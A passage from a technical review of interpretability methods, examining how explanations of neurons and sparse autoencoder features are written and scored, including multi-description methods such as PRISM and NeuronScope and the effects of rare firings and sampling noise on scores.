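The medians differ by only a few points, but the kinds of error differ more. Explanations from the strongest examples were better at rejecting passages on which the feature didn't fire, but worse at recognising weak firings. Scores for all three kinds of explanation fell in the lower deciles, and they fell fastest for explanations based on the strongest examples. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on only the strongest firings would not have shown this.

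For one feature, the strongest examples led to an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range led to a longer explanation that also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The longer explanation scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the narrower one. These words all begin with "buff" but mostly differ in meaning, so the feature may respond largely to spelling, which was not apparent from the strongest examples alone.

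For another feature, the broader examples produced a worse explanation. The strongest examples led to an explanation about food, including leftovers and the pleasure of eating, which scored 0.89. Examples from the whole range led to a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing. They covered too many different contexts for the explainer to find the pattern.

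Combining the strongest examples with others seems sensible, since the strongest make the main concept clear and the others show what else there is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this, giving the explainer up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the firings. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) instead changes the test, drawing examples from four activation bands of equal width and reporting recall for each. Separate figures are useful because an average can hide a failure at low activations. Such sampling is still fairly new, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) observes that most earlier methods concentrated on the strongest examples.

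### Noise or a second meaning

A good argument for concentrating on the strongest examples is that weak activations may be mostly noise. If they are, an explanation that ignores them is correct, and its failure in the lower deciles is not a fault. A feature for Arabic script that Bricken and colleagues studied gives this some support. When its activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were Arabic, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. That 25% is still about 190 times the share of Arabic in the training text, which is 0.13%.

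Bricken and colleagues suggest that inconsistent weak activations could come from an SAE direction at a slight angle to the correct one. If the direction is tilted 10 degrees toward an unrelated concept at right angles to the correct one, the feature will activate about 18% as strongly on that concept as on its own, unless the SAE's offset suppresses the activation. These weak activations would be regular enough to describe as a second concept of the feature, but they would also be an error of the SAE, so weak activations can't always be classified as either noise or meaning.

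Sometimes the test for the concept is wrong. Bricken and colleagues used a simple program to recognise DNA sequences, and many of their DNA feature's weak firings were on text the program didn't recognise as DNA. In the examples they showed, all but two of the disagreements were on real DNA sequences that the program had missed, such as those with spaces between groups of letters.

How much weak firings matter also depends on whether one counts squared or total activation. In the example with A and B, concept B accounts for only 26% of squared activation but 55% of total activation. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. By that standard, B would matter slightly more than A, even though an explanation that omits B scores 0.86.

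Oikarinen and Weng measured effects directly in ResNet-50 by setting one neuron at a time to zero and recording how the model's accuracy and error changed on each image. The 0.2% of images that most strongly activated a neuron accounted for 1.5% of its total effect on average, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. Each of these images therefore had several times the average effect, but there were too few of them to account for most of the neuron's total effect.

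This is strong evidence against explaining a neuron from its top 15 or 100 images, but weaker evidence that the other activations have a meaning. The team added up the sizes of the changes regardless of direction, so random disturbances that help on one image and hurt on the next would count in full. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis that blocked different ranges of activation in image classifiers, likewise concludes that networks use the whole range. But it also finds that some activations have no link to any specific behaviour and matter less.

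Two tests together could separate a second meaning from noise. First, an explanation written only from weak firings should predict other weak firings better than an explanation written the same way for a random direction predicts that direction's. This comparison is needed because Bolukbasi and colleagues showed how easily patterns appear. Second, the unit should fire more often on new text about the proposed concept, taken from a different source, than on other text. These tests would rule out noise, but not a tilted SAE direction, which could pass both.

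Detecting a tilt requires checking how the model uses the firings. Setting the unit to zero only where the second concept occurs should make predictions about that concept consistently worse. Bricken and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Arabic text and found that the feature helped the model both at its top strength and at about half of it. It is still unclear whether the feature also helps on the non-Arabic tokens where it barely fires. They also compared it with an Arabic feature from a second model, trained from a different random start. The two features had a correlation of 0.91, but the second was more specific to Arabic at low activations, which suggests that at least some of the first feature's weak firings on non-Arabic tokens are a fault of the SAE.

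## Writing and scoring several descriptions for one unit

If a weak concept passes such tests, one description of the unit is not enough, and the obvious remedy is to write one for each concept. The researcher must then choose how to turn several descriptions into a score, and that choice determines whether a complete list scores higher than an incomplete one.

The imagined feature fires equally often and strongly on Socrates and Los Angeles. The table compares "Socrates" alone with a list that also includes "Los Angeles", assuming the simulator applies every description without error.

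| How the researcher computes the score | "Socrates" only | Both descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a firing wherever any description applies, on random text | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Score each description alone on random text, then take the best or the average | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Score each description alone, on text without the other concept | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A second description improves the score only when both descriptions are used together to predict the unit's firings. Scored separately, each gets 0.71 because it misses half of the firings. Removing the other concept from the text raises both scores to 1, but "Socrates" would get the same perfect score even if nobody had noticed that the unit also fires on Los Angeles.

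### Logical combinations and weighted sums

Work on image classifiers used joint prediction from the start. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) searched for logical combinations of concepts, such as "cat or dog". According to Oikarinen and Weng, this extended an earlier method that reduced a neuron's activations to on or off and looked for the labelled concept whose image regions overlapped most with the "on" regions. Reducing activations to on or off discards their strength. A 2023 extension split each neuron's activation range into five bands and gave each band its own combination, but this produced about 15 concepts per neuron, which Oikarinen and Weng consider hard to understand.

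Describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts preserves differences in how strongly it activates. A model that matches images to text first estimates how likely each of about 8,400 concepts is to be present in each image. A regression then finds weights that predict the neuron's activation from these probabilities, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Finally, a search builds a short list one concept at a time. At each step it tries the ten concepts with the largest weights, keeps the one that improves the prediction most, and refits the weights. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if no candidate improves the correlation enough.

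Weighted sums also outperformed single descriptions in four image classifiers besides ResNet-50, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.50, compared with 0.05 to 0.23 for the best single-description method. The average list length ranged from 1.5 concepts per neuron in one classifier to 6.1 in another. A short list doesn't necessarily mean that a neuron is monosemantic. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons in the classifiers with short lists either respond to one clear concept or have no good description at all, and the search stops early in both cases.

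### PRISM

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, proposed a method for language models that writes five descriptions for every unit:

1. Run web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens, average the unit's activation over each excerpt, and take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1% of these averages.
2. Turn each excerpt into a vector with an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, and sort the vectors into five groups.
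3. Show Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 most strongly activating excerpts from each group, with the most active tokens in brackets, and ask for a short phrase describing what they have in common.

To score a description, Gemini writes ten new texts that fit it. The main description score is the chance that one of these texts has a higher average activation than a randomly chosen text, so 0.5 is chance level. This score resembles the last row of the table above. It tests whether each description is right, but not whether the list is complete. Random text rarely mentions Los Angeles, so the description "Socrates" could score close to 1 whether or not the list also includes "Los Angeles".

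Kopf and colleagues tested 60 units in each of four models. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, they compared PRISM with the single descriptions that Bills and colleagues published. They also varied the number of groups and ran a control in which each neuron received descriptions written for other neurons.

| Descriptions per neuron in GPT-2 XL | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One, from Bills and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.64 |
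| One, from PRISM | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three, from PRISM | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Five, from PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Ten, from PRISM | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Five, written by PRISM for other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

In the main result, PRISM scores 0.85 against 0.64 for the older descriptions, but this compares the best of five descriptions with a single one. The difference matters because, in the control, the best of five descriptions of the wrong neurons scores 0.65, as much as one description written for the right neuron. With one description each, PRISM still leads by 0.75 to 0.64, though the confidence intervals overlap. Having several descriptions can't explain that lead, but the wider choice of excerpts or the different explainer may.

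PRISM's descriptions do contain real information, since their average score of 0.65 is well above the control's 0.52. But the scores depend heavily on which model writes the test texts. When Kopf and colleagues used the open model Qwen3 32B instead of Gemini to write them, PRISM's best-of-five score fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the older descriptions' score fell from 0.64 to 0.54, which reduced PRISM's lead from 0.21 to 0.04.

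For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best of five descriptions scored 0.71, against 0.55 for an earlier method with one description per neuron. SAE features showed no such gain. The best of five tied with the earlier method at 0.57 in GPT-2 Small and scored lower in Gemma 2, at 0.54 against 0.58. The average over all five descriptions in Gemma 2 was 0.43, which looks worse than guessing. A likely reason is that the paper's formula counts ties as losses. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most text, so a test text that fails to activate it ties with most of the random texts.

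The second measure, the polysemanticity score, is the average similarity between the embeddings of a unit's five descriptions. Despite its name, a lower score indicates a more polysemantic unit. Seven people labelled the groups for eight units and rated how similar their own labels were, and their ratings broadly agreed with the score. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. But the participants worked from groups that PRISM had already made, so the study can't show that the groups correspond to separate concepts.

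One of the paper's main examples is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of it include "Personal experiences or opinions", quantities and time periods, and indefinite articles before certain nouns, and all three score at least 0.98. But almost any long text about personal experiences contains "a" and "an" many times. All three descriptions could score highly even if the neuron responded only to the articles, because the test averages over whole texts and ignores which tokens activate the neuron.

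### NeuronScope

*NeuronScope* splits descriptions instead of text. It collects the excerpts of chatbot conversations and web pages that activate a neuron most strongly, and has GPT-4o write broad explanations that mention every plausible trigger. GPT-4o then breaks these into single conditions, each beginning "This neuron activates when". An embedding model and a clustering algorithm group similar conditions, and the condition nearest the centre of each group represents it. The last stage runs for up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o uses earlier wordings and their scores to propose eight new ones, which a simulator based on Llama 3.1 8B then scores.

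The experiment covered four layers in each of three models, with 200 neurons per layer. The paper's only numerical comparison is with the same method without the last stage. These are averages over the four layers:

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Correlation before rewording | Correlation after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
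| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Both versions split each neuron into the same number of concepts, so the higher correlations come from rewording the descriptions. The experiment doesn't test whether several descriptions predict a neuron better than one. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the method chooses among up to 40 new wordings per concept by their scores on held-out text, and the paper doesn't describe separate text for the final score.

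It is also unclear what each description has to predict. The paper aims to predict activations on text belonging to one concept, but its procedure never sorts the text by concept. If each description instead has to predict all of the neuron's activity, splitting that activity among more concepts lowers the score. For a unit that rarely fires, each description could reach a correlation of at most 0.71 with two equal concepts and 0.45 with five. This might partly explain why Llama, which has the most descriptions per neuron, has the lowest correlations.

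The neurons were those that fired most often in each layer, so the results provide little evidence about rarely firing units. Because the method starts from the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly, it also can't separate out a concept that appears only at lower activations.

### Near-synonyms and the number of groups

PRISM always makes five groups, even for a unit with one concept. If a unit has two concepts, its polysemanticity score can vary with how many groups cover each concept. Suppose two descriptions of the same concept have a similarity of 0.8 and two descriptions of different concepts have a similarity of 0.3. If four groups cover one concept and one covers the other, the average similarity over the ten pairs is 0.60. If the groups divide three to two, it is 0.50.

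The algorithm in *NeuronScope* sets the number of groups automatically, but it can still count one concept several times. An earlier method described one neuron in Llama as firing on the names of certain American cities, most of them college towns. *NeuronScope* gives three descriptions for the same neuron: the token "Rolla", cities known for a notable institution or event, and the names of any populated places. Rolla is one of the college towns, so each description covers most of what the previous one does, and the three may be one concept described at different levels of breadth.

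For another neuron, the six final descriptions include two about comments in code and one about the position of double braces. The braces appear to be the marks that the method puts around activating tokens, so this concept may come from the prompt. Two of the conditions before grouping included words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of the final six descriptions did. A longer list can thus contain duplicates and errors and still omit something the explainer had identified.

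Descriptions with different meanings can also hide a shared cause. PRISM describes one SAE feature in GPT-2 Small as responding to names containing "ib" and to "International Business Machines (a technology company) and cystic fibrosis". Both "IBM" and "fibrosis" contain those letters. Embeddings of meaning would place these texts far apart, even if the feature responds only to spelling.

Predicting activations from all the descriptions jointly limits how much synonyms distort the score. If the simulator predicts the same activation however many descriptions apply, adding "the teacher of Plato" to "Socrates" and "Los Angeles" leaves the score at 1. If it adds the predictions together, mentions of Socrates get twice the predicted activation of mentions of Los Angeles, and the score falls to 0.95. In both cases, the number of descriptions overstates the number of concepts, because two of the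 three descriptions refer to Socrates.

### The price of another description

Joint prediction has its own weakness, which is that a list can gain by covering more text, even with poor descriptions. Suppose that firing is rare and all firings are equally strong. Let a list cover a share $c$ of the firings with precision $P$, and let a new description cover a further share $g$, with no overlap between the text it applies to and the text the list already covers. Since the score is the square root of precision times recall, it rises whenever the new description's precision is above

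$$P\,\frac{c}{2c+g},$$

which is always less than $P/2$. A new description therefore improves the score even if it is only half as precise as the existing list.

For example, someone might add "places in southern California" to "Socrates". If this phrase covers every mention of Los Angeles but is right only 40% of the time, the score rises from 0.71 to 0.76 while the list's precision falls from 1 to 0.57. The next description can then be even less precise and still raise the score.

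A penalty for each additional description can prevent this, but its effect depends on the scale. Oikarinen and Weng require a gain of 0.02 in the correlation $r$. In the simple model with rare, separate concepts, $r^2$ is the share of squared activation that the list covers, so a new concept must add

$$(r+0.02)^2 - r^2 = 0.04\,r + 0.0004 .$$

A concept needs 0.44% of the squared activation to qualify when the list has a correlation of 0.1, and 3.6% when the correlation is 0.9. The same concept can therefore qualify early in the search and fail later.

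Requiring a gain in $r^2$ avoids this, because a separate concept adds the same amount to $r^2$ no matter when it is added to the list. Concept B at strength 1, which the rule based on $r$ leaves out, accounts for 3.8% of the squared activation and would pass a requirement of 0.02 in $r^2$. The 0.02 threshold is still arbitrary for both $r$ and $r^2$, and a researcher who cares about frequent weak firings would need a different measure.

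Varying the number of concepts per neuron seems to matter little for the average score. When Oikarinen and Weng gave every ResNet-50 neuron exactly four concepts, the average correlation was 0.355, and with exactly five it was 0.377. Their variable-length rule also reached 0.377, with an average of 4.7 concepts. They prefer it because it can give longer lists to more complicated neurons.

Reporting the score at each list length would be more informative than choosing one length. With equal, rare concepts and perfect descriptions, a unit with one concept needs one description to reach a score of 0.8, a unit with two needs two, and a unit with ten needs seven. Each score should be compared with a control like Kopf and colleagues', which uses the same number of descriptions taken from other units. The difference would show how much the unit's own descriptions capture beyond what any list of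 that length would.

### Hidden polysemanticity in SAE features

In October 2026, Zhang and Wang argued that training often fails to make the most important SAE features monosemantic, in which case one description may not be enough. They call a feature dominant if, on average over tokens, it accounts for a large share of the total activation of all features. In more than 600 SAEs, they sorted features by dominance into four equal groups and sampled from each.

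A language model wrote one description of each feature from its 20 most strongly activating passages and was told to use no more than 15 words. To test the description, the model then ranked other passages by activation, using only the description. Each set had three passages, one each with high, medium and low activation. The score is the share of sets ranked perfectly, so guessing gives about 17%.

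The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small but statistically clear, and it appeared in 65% of the individual SAEs. It persisted when Zhang and Wang compared features with similar firing rates. In six SAEs, changing the models that wrote and tested the descriptions did not reverse the difference, but its average ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points.

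The pattern is less convincing in larger models. In SAEs for three sizes of Qwen3, from 8 to 32 billion parameters, only 42% to 50% showed lower scores for dominant features, about the share expected with no effect. The share was 75% for Gemma-2-9B.

Even where the difference is real, poor ranking doesn't show that a feature is polysemantic. The feature may respond to one grammatical pattern whose strength is hard to describe in 15 words. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their test doesn't count concepts, and that matching firing rates doesn't rule out a difference in the type of feature. In two SAEs, dominant features ranked about 10 points worse, but an ordinary test of whether the feature fires found almost no difference. Zhang and Wang take this as evidence that older tests overlook the problem. It could also mean that the descriptions predict when dominant features fire as well as they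 do for other features, and do worse only at predicting how strongly they fire.

Longer descriptions didn't remove the difference either. When the word limit rose from 15 to 60 in 28 SAEs, the average length rose from 23 to 35 words and overall accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2%, but dominant features remained between 4 and 5 points behind. This is weak evidence against the idea that these features represent several concepts, because the explainer still received only the passages with the strongest activations, which may not have included a second concept.

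The most direct evidence comes from artificial data with 128 known concepts. Zhang and Wang trained 105 SAEs on these data and identified the single concept and the "either of two concepts" combination that best matched each feature. On separate data, dominant features had an average correlation of 0.62 with their best combination, against 0.36 for other features. This fits the idea that dominant features mix concepts. But dominant features also correlated more strongly with their best single concept (0.45 against 0.27), so they were partly easier to match with anything.

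Another test on artificial data measured how consistently one concept was present when a feature fired, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the concept was always present. Dominant features averaged between 0.08 and 0.09, and the others between 0.10 and 0.11. The difference was again statistically clear, but neither group was close to monosemantic by this measure.

The results therefore support only the claim that, in many SAEs, one short description predicts activation strength slightly less well for dominant features than for other features. This is narrower than the claim that dominant features have hidden polysemanticity. To test the broader claim, one could write several descriptions of each feature, dominant or not, from examples across its whole activation range, and score how well the descriptions together predict its activations. If dominant features have more concepts,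 their scores should improve more with the extra descriptions.

Zhang and Wang also found the opposite problem, where several features may share one concept. Dominant features typically had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average feature, judging by the directions that the SAE adds to the reconstruction. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, two features have similar directions, but one fires on "they" and the other on "he" and "she". Each could have an accurate description, but a reader who saw only one description would underestimate how widely the SAE uses that direction.

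## When the scoring text contains few or no activations

A researcher can test a unit's descriptions only on text that makes the unit fire. For most SAE features, a small random sample contains no such text. Researchers usually add text that activates the feature strongly, but they have to find that text first, and they leave features out of the results when they find too little.

### How often random text contains a rare feature

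If a feature fires on a share $p$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the chance that $n$ random tokens contain at least one firing is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

Five fragments of 64 tokens, the number of random fragments in the scoring sets of Cunningham and colleagues, make 320 tokens.

| Firing rate | Average number of firings in 320 tokens | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.2 | 96% |
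| 1 in 1,000 | 0.32 | 27% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.032 | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.3% |

Bricken and colleagues report that their features typically fire on between one token in 1,000 and one in a million, so a set of this size would usually contain no activations of a given feature. For a feature that fires on one token in 100,000, a researcher would need about 300,000 random tokens, or 4,700 fragments, for a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once.

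The real chances are lower because activations cluster. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied fires on every token of one short passage they show. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. If those tokens were scattered at random, five random 64-token fragments would have a 34% chance of including at least one. If they came in solid blocks of 64, the chance would be only 0.6%.

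Most features lie between these extremes. If a feature fires on an average of $m$ tokens in the fragments where it fires at all, the share of fragments that contain it is $64p/m$. With a firing rate of one in 1,000 and $m = 16$, the chance of finding it in five fragments is 2% rather than 27%. The average number of firings is still 0.32, but they come in groups of about sixteen, and sixteen firings in one passage about one subject test an explanation little better than a single firing does. Taking short samples from many documents helps. For the 100 million tokens behind their feature displays, Bricken and colleagues took only ten tokens from each document excerpt.

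### When the correlation is undefined

If a feature never fires in the scoring set, all its activations equal their average, and the correlation formula becomes zero divided by zero. The same happens if the simulator predicts the same value for every token. Bricken and colleagues ran into the second case, usually because Claude predicted zero for every token. They recorded a score of zero in these cases, which produced a visible peak in their distribution of scores.

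A researcher could also discard undefined scores, and this choice can greatly affect the score of an incomplete explanation. The imagined feature that fires on Socrates and Los Angeles does so on one token in 10,000 overall, so about 3% of 320-token sets contain a firing, and nearly all of those contain exactly one. If the simulator applies the explanation "Socrates" without error, the score is 1 when that firing is on Socrates. When it is on Los Angeles, the simulator predicts zero throughout and the score is undefined.

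The correct score, on unlimited text, is 0.71, but no set with a single firing can produce it. If the researcher discards undefined scores, every remaining score is 1, and the scores don't show that the explanation is missing a concept. Counting undefined scores as zero instead gives an average of 0.50 over sets with one firing. Over all sets, including the 97% with no firing, the average is 0.02, and even the complete explanation "Socrates or Los Angeles" averages 0.03.

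A recorded zero can therefore mean either that the explanation failed or that nobody tested it. It would be better to report the number of undefined scores separately and say whether the feature or the simulator was constant.

### Features that drop out

Most studies avoid undefined scores by leaving out features that fire too rarely. Cunningham and colleagues require a feature's activation to vary in at least 20 of 50,000 fragments, which total 3.2 million tokens. This rule is much stricter for features whose firings cluster. A feature that fires once in each fragment where it appears must fire on at least about one token in 160,000, while a feature that fires sixteen times in each must fire on at least one in 10,000.

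When Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the layers that contain a model's neurons, many features never fired. Outside the early layers, fewer than half of the features in a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons might be active enough to score.

Bricken and colleagues excluded 460 dead and nearly dead features, which made up 11% of their dictionary. They had good reason to leave out the nearly dead ones, which fired on fewer than one token in a million. Features this rare tend to form a separate cluster in the team's dictionaries, and almost none in that cluster are interpretable. The team suspects that they are a by-product of SAE training, partly because more of them die when training runs longer.

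A feature that is silent on one sample may still fire elsewhere. If it never fires in 10 million random tokens, its rate on that kind of text is probably below one in 3 million, but its rate on other text could be much higher. Paulo and colleagues counted firings for an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on Gemma 2 9B:

| Text | Length of excerpts in tokens | Features that never fire | Features that fire at most about 200 times |
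|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama, 10 million tokens | 256 | 15% | 30% |
| RedPajama | 1,024 | 5% | not reported |
| The Pile | 256 | 1% | 15% |

RedPajama and the Pile are large collections of mostly web text, but the Pile is closer to the SAE's training data. Excerpts of 1,024 tokens also match the length used in training, and some features may respond only to patterns that develop over a long passage. Two-thirds of the features that looked dead in short excerpts fired in longer ones.

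Even 200 firings in 10 million tokens is only one per 50,000 tokens, so for 30% of this dictionary, five random fragments would have at most a 0.6% chance of containing even one firing.

### One false alarm

When a scoring set does contain a firing, it often contains only one. If the simulator predicts that firing and nothing else, the score is 1. One false positive among the other 319 tokens lowers the score to 0.71, and nine lower it to 0.31. With ten real firings in a set ten times as large, one false positive would lower the score only to 0.95.

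Missed firings have a similar effect. Suppose an explanation covers a share $c$ of a feature's firings and the simulator raises no false alarms, so that the correct score is about $\sqrt{c}$. With $n$ independent firings in the scoring set, the standard error of the measured score is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{4n}} .$$

For an explanation that covers half of the firings, the formula gives 0.16 with five firings and 0.05 with fifty. The number of tokens affects the result only by changing the number of firings. For a feature that fires on one token in 100,000, fifty firings require about 5 million random tokens, or 78,000 fragments, and more if the firings cluster.

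That much text would remove the noise, but false alarms could still greatly lower a rare feature's score. Suppose the simulator predicts every real firing but also raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 of the other tokens. On unlimited random text, the score is 0.95 for a feature that fires on one token in 100, 0.71 for one in 1,000, and 0.10 for one in 100,000. The last score is deservedly low, because 99% of the predicted firings do not occur.

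A small scoring set would hide this. In most sets of 320 tokens, the rarest feature never fires. The sets where it does fire usually contain no false alarm, and their average score is 0.91. A researcher who kept only sets with a defined score would therefore report 0.91 instead of the correct value, 0.10.

Bricken and colleagues reweighted their scoring examples to match the frequencies in ordinary text. Because features activate rarely, random examples then carried almost all the weight, and many features' scores fell close to zero. They note that this weighting heavily penalises even a small rate of false alarms and favours overly narrow explanations. They did not use it for their main results.

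Cunningham and colleagues expected small random samples to underestimate the true correlation, because a small sample will probably miss the strong activations that dominate the correlation and test the explanation on weak ones instead. Their procedure also biases scores upward, because it accepts a random fragment only if the feature's activation varies within it. In the accepted fragments, a feature that normally fires on one token in 100,000 fires on at least one token in 64, more than 1,500 times its usual rate. With five such fragments, the simulator that should score 0.10 would average about 0.97. Scarce firings can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on how the researcher handles sets with no firings.

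### Drawing the examples again

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, from July 2026, measured how much scores change when the features stay the same and the procedure varies. The team used an SAE with 16,384 features for Pythia-160M and one with 65,536 features for Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model. They calculated simulation scores, the detection and fuzzing scores of Paulo and colleagues, and the purity scores of Puri and colleagues.

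They varied one choice at a time. They tried four corpora, five random draws of examples, two explainers, and the original wording of each explanation against three paraphrases. From each corpus they took 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens. Their main measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} ,$$

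where the first variance is that of lasting differences between features and the second is that of a single feature's scores across conditions. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and the team calls anything below 0.5 poor. The estimate can fall slightly below zero if features' average scores lie even closer together than the variation within each feature would lead one to expect. Each cell gives the result for Pythia first and Apertus second.

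| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The wording of an explanation hardly affected its simulation score. But when the team redrew the examples, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another no more than two random lists would.

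Each of these draws took ten sequences from the 100 that activated the feature most, rather than from random text, and the explainer wrote a new explanation each time. Scores can therefore be very unstable even with activating text, if the researcher uses only a little of it.

The new explanations don't seem to be the main cause of the instability. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced the explanation printed in the paper, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", which received simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The other two explanations were very similar and scored 0.50 and −0.18. The team concludes that the scoring text causes the instability, and that a researcher cannot detect it by checking whether the explanations agree.

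For simulation scores on Pythia, the main text attributes 59% of the variance to the draw. The appendix gives 50%, with 38% for the corpus and 2% for the type of SAE. The five shares in the appendix total about 100%, leaving nothing for differences between features, so they are best read as the relative sizes of the five effects. The appendix also gives a range of 46% to 54% for the draw, which seems too narrow for an estimate from five draws.

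Much of this variance comes from shifts that affect all features together. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. On Apertus it was 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, in the same order. The similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. Perhaps the random number generator picked the same positions in the list of 100 sequences for every feature and both models, and some sets of positions made the task easier.

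Scoring more features does not remove a shift shared by all the features in a draw. With about 240 features, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average in any one Pythia draw is only about ±0.04, but another draw could move the average by 0.6. The standard type of SAE averaged 0.76 on Pythia, and the Matryoshka type, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, averaged 0.60. On Apertus, the Matryoshka SAE scored slightly higher than the standard one. Differences of this size mean little unless both SAEs are scored on several draws.

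The shared shift also makes the ICC understate how reliably the scores rank features. Subtracting each draw's average would raise the ICC to roughly 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, judging by the published averages and standard deviations. Those values are still very poor, and a researcher would have to average about 20 draws on Pythia and about 70 on Apertus to reach the 0.75 that the team calls good.

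It is less certain that the original simulation method is this unreliable. The team describes its simulator as predicting an activation for every token, but with the printed prompt it would give one number per text. If the team used that prompt, each score is a correlation over perhaps ten or twenty numbers. With no true relation, such correlations have a standard deviation of 0.33 for ten texts and 0.23 for twenty. The scores in each draw had standard deviations between 0.21 and 0.35, so chance could account for most of the differences between features. Predictions for every token would supply more data, although tokens from the same passage are not independent.

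### Sampling noise and real differences between corpora

A feature's score can differ between Wikipedia and computer code because the feature behaves differently there, or because one sample happened to contain easier examples. A researcher needs several samples from each corpus to separate these effects. Suppose a feature's true score has variance $\sigma_c^2$ across corpora, and sampling within a corpus adds variance $\sigma_e^2$. The difference between two scores then has variance $2\sigma_e^2$ if they come from the same corpus and $2(\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2)$ if they come from different corpora. The excess, $2\sigma_c^2$, measures how much the true score depends on the corpus. Averaging over more samples from each corpus reduces the sampling noise but not the true differences between corpora.

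*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* has only one sample for each corpus, so its low ICC across corpora reflects both sampling noise and real differences between corpora. It argues that noise plays a large part, because scores were unstable even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. The results for redrawn examples support this. One Pythia feature scored 0.81 on the Pile, with an explanation about products and services, and 0.44 on Wikipedia, with one about disclosures and directives. Even this gap could be noise, since the algebra feature's score moved by more than twice as much within a single corpus.

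A feature's score can also stay similar across corpora when its explanation changes. Another Pythia feature scored 0.87 on the Pile, where the explanation was about bacteria and infection, and 0.79 on code, where it was about computer viruses. The feature may respond to a broad idea of infection or to two separate concepts. In either case, each corpus showed only part of what the feature responds to, and this was not apparent from the scores.

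Counts of firings give clearer evidence of real dependence on the corpus, since they involve no explainer or simulator. Random variation between samples might change whether a particular rare feature fires, but such changes would largely cancel out over 131,000 features. If the two samples were of similar size, random variation could not explain why 15% of features never fired on RedPajama and only 1% never fired on the Pile. Many of the features that Paulo and colleagues would have had to omit on one corpus could be scored on the other.

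### Averages over the features that remain

The choice of corpus also determined which features the team could score in the Pythia and Apertus experiments. In the Pile sample, 258 Pythia features had at least one activating sequence, compared with 215 in the Wikipedia sample and 190 in all four corpora. Across the four corpora, 264 Apertus features had at least one activating sequence, but only 130 had at least ten. Requiring ten examples removed 51% of the Apertus features and 45% of the Pythia features.

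Even the 264 features were selected from a sample of 2,000 Apertus features. The team attributes the scarcity to the average firing rate, about 0.24% of tokens. But at that rate, a feature would fire almost 800 times in 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens. Either firing is very uneven across features, or the team excluded many features that did fire by ignoring any whose activation never exceeded 100.

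An average over the surviving features describes only those that fire often enough on the chosen corpus, so it can reveal little about the whole dictionary when many features are missing. If a share $S$ of features survives with average score $A$, and the missing features would average between 0 and 1, the average over all features lies between $SA$ and $SA + (1-S)$. If the surviving features average 0.50, this range is 0.44 to 0.56 for the exclusions by Bricken and colleagues. For the ten-example rule on Apertus, it is 0.25 to 0.75, before counting the features that had already dropped out.

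The true average's place in the range depends on why the missing features are rare. If they resemble the rarest cluster that Bricken and colleagues described, most have no good explanation, and the average is more likely to be near the low end. But a feature for a specialised subject may be rare and still easy to explain, and it would fire regularly on a corpus that covers that subject.

The treatment of rarely firing features matters when comparing dictionaries of different sizes. On RedPajama, Paulo and colleagues found that about 10% of features fired fewer than 200 times in an SAE with 16,000 features, compared with 30% in one with 131,000. A rule that requires at least 200 firings would therefore keep about 90% of the smaller dictionary and 70% of the larger. If the features that passed averaged 0.50 in both dictionaries and the excluded features counted as zero, the overall averages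 would be 0.45 and 0.35. The larger dictionary would still have about six times as many features that pass the rule.
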